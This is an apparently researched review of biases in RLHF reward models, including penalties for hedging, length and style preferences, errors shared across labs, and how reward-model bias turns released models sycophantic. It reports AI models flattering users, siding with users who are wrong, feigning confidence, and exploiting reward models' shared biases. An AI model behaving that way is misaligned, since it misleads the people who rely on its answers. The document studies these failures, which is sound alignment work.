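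But each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If every claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with fifteen has a 54% chance. Hosking and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and contained fewer factual errors. A rater who values the extra information in a longer answer but doesn't check it will miss the added errors.

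The most direct test of a bias toward length would ask people to choose between an answer and the same answer padded with text that adds nothing. None of these studies did this. The test would need raters who hadn't seen it before, since padding is easy to spot once you know to look for it.

Confidence can be a useful sign too. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express how sure they were. The models were right in 53% of their certain answers and 32% of their hedged ones. If one model gives a certain answer, another gives a hedged one, and their mistakes are independent, only the certain answer is right in 0.53 × 0.68 ≈ 36% of cases, and only the hedged answer in 0.47 × 0.32 ≈ 15%. When exactly one is right, a rater who knows nothing about the subject will therefore choose correctly about 71% of the time by always picking the certain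 answer.

That makes confidence a sensible guide for a rater who can't check the facts, but rewarding it in training makes it less reliable. A model can learn to sound certain without knowing more, and a larger share of its certain answers will then be wrong. The models in the study already expressed neither certainty nor doubt in 95% of answers unless the prompt asked them to, and the trivia players trusted such plain answers almost as much as emphatic ones.

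Users may keep doing worse long after a chatbot stops being overconfident. In another version of the trivia game, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the chatbot had been right. Five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds lowered their scores, which stayed lower in the later rounds even though the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy again.

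## Do reward models from different makers make the same mistakes?

Reward models from different makers make some of the same mistakes, but not all. In a comparison of five public models, all five tended to give lower scores to answers that admitted uncertainty and often favored answers that agreed with users who were wrong. But the oldest model favored padded answers, while the newer ones penalized them.

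### Five models on questions with known answers

For *One Bias After Another*, Stanford researchers tested five reward models from three makers: three from Skywork AI's V2 series, one from Ai2, and an older one that the open-source project OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa, a small model. The three Skywork models went through the same training process but have different base models. The one based on Qwen3 8B also supplied the rewards in Rufus-Air's RLHF stage.

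Most of the tests used four benchmarks with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics, here as multiple choice), MMLU (general knowledge), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mix of tasks). Because the answers were known, the researchers could hold correctness constant, which most studies of human raters couldn't do.

To test hedging, they wrote each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model would rank the versions like this:

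> correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

To test agreement, they added a suggested answer to the user's question and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. The hedging figures below are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Prefers a direct wrong answer to a hedged one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
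|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 66% | 9 points | 63% | 60% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 23 points | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 27 points | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 87% | 23 points | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 95% | 31 points | 43% | 84% |

On every benchmark, all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, except that Ai2's model chose the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA. Hedging a correct answer made the models less accurate at picking it over a direct wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

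This penalty often had little to do with whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU questions where Skywork's Llama model could, it scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time. Where it couldn't, the figure was 98.6%, so it was evidently responding to the phrase itself. The test used only one hedging phrase, at the start of very short answers, so doubt expressed halfway through a long answer may lower the score less.

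The models varied more in how often they agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models chose it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could pick the right answer without a suggestion. The rate also depended on the subject. Ai2's model chose the wrong suggestion 76% of the time on GSM8K but only 27% on PlausibleQA. OpenAssistant's 63% may partly reflect instability rather than agreement with the user, because its model often switched away from the right answer even when the user had suggested it.

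The three Skywork models ranged from 24% to 43%, so reward models that share a training process can differ in the size of a bias. Some of the difference may come from their base models, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that base models pass their biases on to reward models.

### Length, with the sign reversed

The length test used mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved many times. For each problem, the researchers took one correct solution (about 171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (about 184 words), then had Llama expand the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether it saw the original or the expanded version.

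| Reward model | Picks the normal correct solution | Picks the padded correct solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |

OpenAssistant's model did better than chance only when the correct solution was the long one. The other four lost accuracy when the correct solution was padded. Penalizing padding is reasonable in itself, but here it led the models to choose a wrong answer over a right one. *One Bias After Another* attributes the reversal to overcorrection, because Skywork AI and Ai2 had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. That's plausible, although the researchers didn't train the same model with and without the curation.

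Whether a reward model favors longer or shorter answers also depends on the test, so a Skywork model can penalize length in mathematics and reward it in conversation. When the researchers compared 64 answers to each of several hundred general chat prompts, the three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13. Ai2's model still gave longer answers slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.06.

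The models' position biases also ran in opposite directions. When a question listed its possible answers, OpenAssistant's model favored the last option over the first, and the other four did the opposite. A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity reduced the length, hedging and position biases, but it couldn't cleanly remove the bias toward agreeing with users who were wrong.

Two labs' reward models can both react to an irrelevant feature but push their policies in different directions. Training against OpenAssistant's model would favor padded mathematics answers, while training against Ai2's would favor shorter ones.

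### Whose writing style do they reward?

The Stanford researchers also tested whether reward models favor text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They took 4,800 answers that 24 models had written to real users' prompts, and measured how probable each answer was under ten chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each chat model m, they calculated

> familiarity = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same figure under the other nine

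Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a text probable for every model, such as plain wording. A positive result means the answer looks more like m's writing than the other models'. The researchers then correlated familiarity with the reward.

The correlations were weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. All five reward models had their highest correlation with the chat model Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.18 to 0.37. The correlation with Llama 2 7B's style was positive for OpenAssistant's reward model (0.16), negative for the Skywork models (−0.12 to −0.21), and near zero for Ai2's.

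Training on Qwen2.5's answers doesn't easily explain why the reward models share a preference for Qwen2.5's style, at least for OpenAssistant's model, which dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5's release. The test doesn't hold quality constant, so the answers to which Qwen2.5 assigns high probability may just be better.

### Where reward models part from people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer the same answers as people, which questions with known answers can't show. They changed one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, and a language model rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

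They did this for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on version 0.2 of Skywork AI's 2024 data.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at around 15%, because people favored lists nearly as much as the models did. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so overall people slightly preferred less of these features.

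Some of the 39.4% must come from inconsistent human judgements, since three votes don't always settle a matter of taste. But random noise would only weaken a positive correlation, not make it negative.

The results on flattery here differed from those in the Stanford study. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The questions here involved opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, while the Stanford questions had right answers. A reward model that handles flattery well on opinion questions may still favor agreement over accuracy on factual ones.

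Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the answer pairs that all four reward models were trained on. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but the reward model ArmoRM had supplied most of the labels in Skywork's collection. The gap between the models and people may therefore have started with ArmoRM's labels.

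### Can several reward models correct one another?

If reward models make different mistakes, a lab could average their scores and let the mistakes cancel. As with the count of independent judges, the result depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose there are n models, each model's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the average error adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

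> (n · s² + n(n − 1) · c · s²) / n² = s² · (c + (1 − c)/n)

Suppose each reward model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation c. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors (c = 0) reduces the error variance to 0.2s². With c = 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.6s², and averaging a hundred would still leave 0.505s².

Averaging the scores of several reward models shrinks the errors particular to each model but doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If five reward models each add 0.405 to the score of a longer answer, their average adds 0.405 too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained against a group of reward models with a shared bias converges on what their biased average favors.

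*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that comparing reward models' scores can't reveal a bias they all share. If every model adds the same bonus for a list, the scores look the same as they would if lists really made answers that much better. Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. Finding shared errors requires outside evidence, such as careful human checks or questions with known answers.

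In an early test of averaging at Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task and size, they then fine-tuned each version five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models.

The 25 models were similarly accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between chatbot answers with 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Because the models disagree, averaging their scores can improve the picks. On a summarization task, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, as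 judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

Averaging reward models didn't remove the faults they shared. After reinforcement learning against five averaged reward models, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data did, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. The summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the training rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

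Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the policy toward answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models can be wrong in the same way. Their reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same preferences. Reward models from different companies could differ more, so their errors might cancel out better.

The Stanford figures suggest that averaging OpenAssistant's reward model with the others could offset some of the length bias, because their length errors have opposite signs. Averaging wouldn't fix the penalty for hedging, which all five models have.

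### What public models can tell us about private ones

Labs seldom let outsiders test their reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that Meta, Mistral and Google had released language models but not the reward models used to train them. Research on public reward models can still show which biases arise easily from common methods and which depend on one maker's choices.

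Christian and colleagues had ten of the best public reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. But the models also tended to overvalue common words, much as raters seem to prefer familiar text. Chatbots rarely answer in one word, so the differences may matter less in practice.

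In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) varied only the preference data, using the same method to train reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on either PRISM or Community Alignment. With both datasets, the models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. They also picked up quirks specific to one dataset. Those trained on PRISM learned which chatbots' answers people usually preferred, and favored text that resembled those answers. Private reward models are more likely to share the reliance on simple features than the dataset-specific quirks, unless their makers use the same data.

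The closest evidence on the leading labs comes from using their chatbots as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, three such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

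Part of this similarity may come from wrong labels in the benchmarks. If 4% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged 4% of the pairs, accuracy would be about 92% and the measured correlation about 0.46, even though the judges shared no weakness. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the similarity. They trained three small open models with GRPO, and the correlation between the resulting judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so training with the same algorithm doesn't by itself make errors more alike. A chatbot acting as a judge may also have different faults from the reward model that helped train it.

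The Stanford researchers tested Rufus-Air's reward model, so no such inference is needed there. For a lab that trains its own reward model on ordinary preference data, a reasonable first guess is that the model penalizes hedging. The direction of any length bias is much harder to guess, because it differs even among public models. The lab could find out by scoring a few hundred pairs of answers, and could publish the results without releasing the model.

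## Do shared biases in reward models come from preference data or from the base model?

Shared biases come from both the preference data and the base model, and which matters more probably depends on the bias. Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma rank words about freedom and love differently, even after training on identical preference data. The evidence on biases towards longer answers and agreement with the user is more limited, and points more towards the data. Raters' choices may also affect a model's vocabulary, but little evidence supports the popular story that ChatGPT got the word "delve" from African raters.

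### Two datasets, two starting models

A reward model starts as a language model, usually one that has already been trained to follow instructions, so it has tendencies before training on any preference pairs. Researchers can separate these tendencies from the effect of the data by training four reward models, one for each combination of two starting models and two preference datasets, and measuring the same bias in all four.

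| Comparison | If the data causes the bias | If the starting model causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different starting models | Same bias | Different biases |
| Different data, same starting model | Different biases | Same bias |

Preference data and the base model can both contribute to the same bias. Suppose reward models built on base model A pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time when trained on one dataset and 66% when trained on another, while those built on base model B do so 58% and 54% of the time. Changing the base model shifts the rate by 12 points and changing the dataset shifts it by 4, so the base model has three times as large an effect.

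If all four reward models had the same bias, the experiment couldn't identify the cause, because both datasets or both base models might have that bias. The researchers would then need a dataset without the bias, such as one in which longer answers win exactly half the time.

### Love and freedom

In their 2025 study of one-word answers, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. When asked to score answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored versions of "freedom" highest. The follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reports that the developer had trained both on the same preference data, and that the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in the differences between the ten reward models'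 token rankings.

That percentage may overstate the effect. When Christian and colleagues also controlled for developer, size and rank on the RewardBench test, rank explained most of the similarity between models, and the base model's separate contribution was no longer significant at the 5% level. Ten models are too few to separate these factors well, especially base model and rank, since three of the four Gemma-based models ranked in the top five and all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th.

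The 2026 study tested the difference more thoroughly, with 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. It used psychologists' lists of words about agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher regardless of the question.

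Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favored communion (love and friendship) over agency, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers found the same pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns before and after the companies' post-training. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher even before post-training, when no rater had judged either model's answers.

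They also adapted the idea behind DPO, in which the difference between two language models defines a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the score is

> ½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 60% in Llama scores about 0.63. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model would use, even if one model gives them a thousand times the other's probability. In a comparison of the two small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, after the pair of asterisks that starts bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with model sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

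### Training on identical data

The public reward models differ in more than their starting models, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used two preference datasets with no overlap. One was Skywork AI's, with about 77,000 pairs. The other was Unified Feedback, a larger collection from which they drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

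During training on the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". Training on the same data therefore made the two models more similar, but the rankings settled about a third of the way through, and a gap remained at the end.

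The amount of data mattered more than the choice of dataset, which made little difference. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. Only Unified Feedback was large enough to test this, so 100,000 pairs from another source might not have the same effect.

A third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion even more strongly than Gemma. The gap between it and the other two didn't close even with the largest sample, and seemed to widen with the Skywork data. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, also had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developer had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

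These results come from short answers, and the reward models the researchers trained had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, although the public ones in the study had up to 27 billion. The researchers started from instruction-tuned models, so some of the difference could come from Meta's and Google's post-training, even if the difference began earlier. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals fixed. Full training might have removed more of the inherited preference.

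### The same comparison with language models

Two other groups trained different starting models on the same datasets and tested the resulting language models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, three times per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer towards it.

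Each model's 32 scores formed a profile. The average distance between profiles was 11% smaller for models with the same pretraining than for models with different pretraining, but only 4% smaller for models that shared instruction data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, though models with the same pretraining still differed a lot. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, which could explain part of the result, but Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

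In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on preference data from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO. They then had the models choose what to say about things such as a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

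Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, whichever dataset or algorithm the researchers used. But training on UltraFeedback made both models more informative than training on HH-RLHF did, and HH-RLHF made both put more weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models didn't converge. The experiment may understate the effect of the data, because every PPO run used ArmoRM as the reward model, and ArmoRM had learned from parts of both datasets.

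### Do length and agreement follow the same pattern?

Christian's team tested values, which preference data may rarely address. Few pairs of answers offer a choice between love and freedom, so training may do little to change which one the starting model prefers. Most pairs differ in length, so raters' choices give the reward model plenty of evidence about how they judge length, and the data probably has more influence on a length bias.

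The Stanford comparison of five public reward models gives some support to this idea because it covers three of the four combinations of developer and base model: Skywork AI's models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and Ai2's built on Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the base model shifted how often the models sided with a mistaken user by 7 points, and changing the developer shifted it by 27. The developer also mattered more for padded answers (17.5 points versus 6.4) and for preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged one (21 versus 8).

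This is only one comparison, and Ai2 and Skywork AI may have used different training settings as well as different data. The size of the starting model also matters, as the gap between Skywork's two Qwen3 models showed.

### What this means for labs that share data or models

Two labs that buy the same preference dataset may still get different reward models if they start from different language models. The reward models may share biases that the data clearly rewards, such as a preference for lists, but differ on matters the data rarely covers.

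Labs can also share a bias without sharing any raters. The reward models behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Amazon's Rufus-Air both started from Qwen3 models. If Qwen3 leans towards communion as Qwen2.5 does, both companies' reward models may have inherited that preference, and changing data vendors wouldn't remove it.

This is less likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own base models. Those models could still have similar tendencies if they learned from similar text, but two companies' models can acquire different values in pretraining, as Llama and Gemma did.

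### Do raters' favorite words reach the model?

Chatbots overuse certain words, and raters may be part of the reason. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times in the tuned model's. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by chatbots, 28 were more common after tuning. Much of that research concerned ChatGPT, so OpenAI's and Meta's models seem to overuse some of the same words.

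To see whether raters like the words that Llama's tuning had made common, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with more of these words. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

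A reward model fitted to those choices would score that abstract about 0.10 higher, a quarter of the gap that a 60% preference produces. The effect is small but statistically significant, and is consistent with raters' choices helping to spread these words. It doesn't show that those choices caused the whole increase, because the tuned Llama had also been through supervised fine-tuning and safety training.

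### Did "delve" come from African raters?

The best-known explanation of this kind is that ChatGPT may have learned the word "delve" from Nigerian raters. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024) summarizes this theory from the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies often outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. Hern's article followed a Twitter argument in which Nigerians objected to Paul Graham's suggestion that "delve" is a sign of bad writing.

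The experiment with African raters can't test this theory. Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing "delve" and other well-known chatbot words, because people might already associate them with AI. They also had no raters from richer countries for comparison. The small preference they found could come from the participants' dialect or age, or from a habit of treating impressive words as a sign of quality when skimming an unfamiliar text.

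Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), gives the theory little support. They searched samples of English from around the world for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve", and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. They also asked 201 people in India to compare abstracts. When one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants tended to prefer the other. By then they may have learned to associate the word with ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of what raters liked before ChatGPT's release.

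*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) uses a natural experiment in which Scale AI's Remotasks platform cut off workers in Nigeria in March 2024, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi measured how far each model's use of word pairs was from Nigerian and American English, on a scale from 0 to 1. Post-training moved Llama 2 away from both, by 0.003 for Nigerian English and 0.007 for American English. It moved Llama 3.1 slightly further from Nigerian English than from American English. Llama 2 also used fewer contractions after post-training, a feature of formal Nigerian English.

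These differences are tiny, and other changes to Meta's post-training between the two releases could explain them. Chooi had to infer that Meta used Nigerian raters for Llama 2. The two samples of human English contained different kinds of writing, which could also affect the distances.

The figures for "delve" itself are inconclusive. The word was about four times as common in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but the Nigerian figure comes from five word pairs, which probably represent two or three uses of the word. Llama 3.1 used "delve" more often than Llama 2, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but those counts were also very small.

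Raters may well have helped make "delve" common, but the evidence doesn't show that Nigerian English was the reason. A better test would have raters in Nigeria, India and the United States compare the same pairs of texts, under the same instructions and time limits. It would also need to use words that people don't yet associate with chatbots.

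## How much of a reward model's bias reaches the released models?

How much of a reward model's bias reaches the released model depends on the bias, the training method and the lab. In theory, training can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a near-certainty in the policy. Released models from every lab tested tend to agree with users too readily, but the failure rate ranged from 26% to 64% in the newest comparison. Three open models already had most of this tendency before any preference training.

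### From 60% to 98%

In the earlier example, the longer of two equally good answers scored 0.405 higher because raters chose it 60% of the time. By the RLHF formula, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

> exp(0.405 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model wrote the longer answer half the time, the trained policy writes it about 98% of the time, even though raters chose the shorter one in 40% of comparisons.

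| β | Odds multiplied by | Long answers, starting from 50% | Long answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

A larger β is the simplest protection against the reward model's bias. Training only briefly, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference rewards, also helps, because the formula describes a policy that has finished training. Dropping the KL penalty, as Ai2 did for Olmo, in effect sets β to zero, so little besides the length of training limits the drift.

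Other rewards can offset the bonus. If a second reward scores the shorter answer 0.3 higher, the gap falls to 0.105, and with β = 0.1 the longer answer's share rises from 50% to 74% instead of 98%. A direct penalty on length works the same way.

Some methods depend more on the order of the scores than on the size of the gap between them. Suppose a lab samples four equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If half the model's answers are long, the lab has a 15 in 16 (94%) chance of keeping a long one, because it keeps a short one only when all four are short. The chance is the same whether the bonus for length is 0.405 or 0.004. GRPO behaves similarly because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With both methods, real differences in quality usually outweigh a tiny bonus, so the bonus matters mainly when answers are almost equally good.

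In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues ran RLHF on three preference datasets and found that longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. They used small models and early reward models, and several newer reward models penalize padding, so the results are better evidence of how strong length bias can be than of how strong it is now.

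### When does agreement grow?

Agreement is more complicated than length because the best answer depends on whether the user is right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model endorse more false beliefs. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a mistaken user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ the average among answers that correct the user. In the notation used here, training changes the share that agree by

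> p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement with the mistake grows when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, p is close to zero, and agreement stays rare unless the reward gap is very large.

Comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough when β is large, but when β is small, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.8 and 10% score 1.5, for a lower average of 0.87. If half the answers agreed at the start, training with β = 1 lowers that share to 47%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 94%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers with the highest scores.

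The rewards in turn depend on how raters judged pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the reward model fits those choices well, it favors agreement when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. The average can be negative even if raters favor agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favors correction.

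Shapira and colleagues turned factual questions into prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the rates were similar across reward models of different designs.

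They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the rest, so a lab's overall result depends on its mix of prompts. Across all the prompts, a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

### Three open models, stage by stage

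*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image when criticism is warranted.

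| Test and model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
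| Sides with the user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT raised social sycophancy much more, by 27 to 35 points. The biggest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, during OLMo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, which relied mainly on program checks.

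These results weaken the common view that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, but they don't cover the full path from raters to a reward model to a policy. The three models learned directly from preference pairs, and for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, language models supplied the preferences. Larger models trained by RLHF on human choices could behave differently.

The SFT data may also carry older preferences, because much of it was written by language models that had already been through preference training. A preference that began with OpenAI's raters could reach Olmo through answers from GPT-4.1, and it would appear in the comparison as an effect of SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence.

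### Sycophancy across labs

In *Social Sycophancy* (May 2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy that the stage-by-stage study later used. They gave 3,027 personal questions to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and had GPT-4o label the answers. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, versus 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, versus 60% for people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 0.61 across four such behaviors, while GPT-4o, the three Llama models and the two Mistral models averaged 0.83 to 0.84.

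The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they excused the writer in 44% of cases where Reddit's readers had found fault. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 65% for Llama 3 8B. Gemini also faulted 47% of the writers whom readers had cleared, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, so its low rate partly reflects a tendency to find fault in general.

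Preference data can explain only some of the models' sycophancy. In 1,404 advice requests from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M, Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were more validating and less direct than rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. Accepting the user's framing may come from pretraining, since the base models in the stage-by-stage study already did it.

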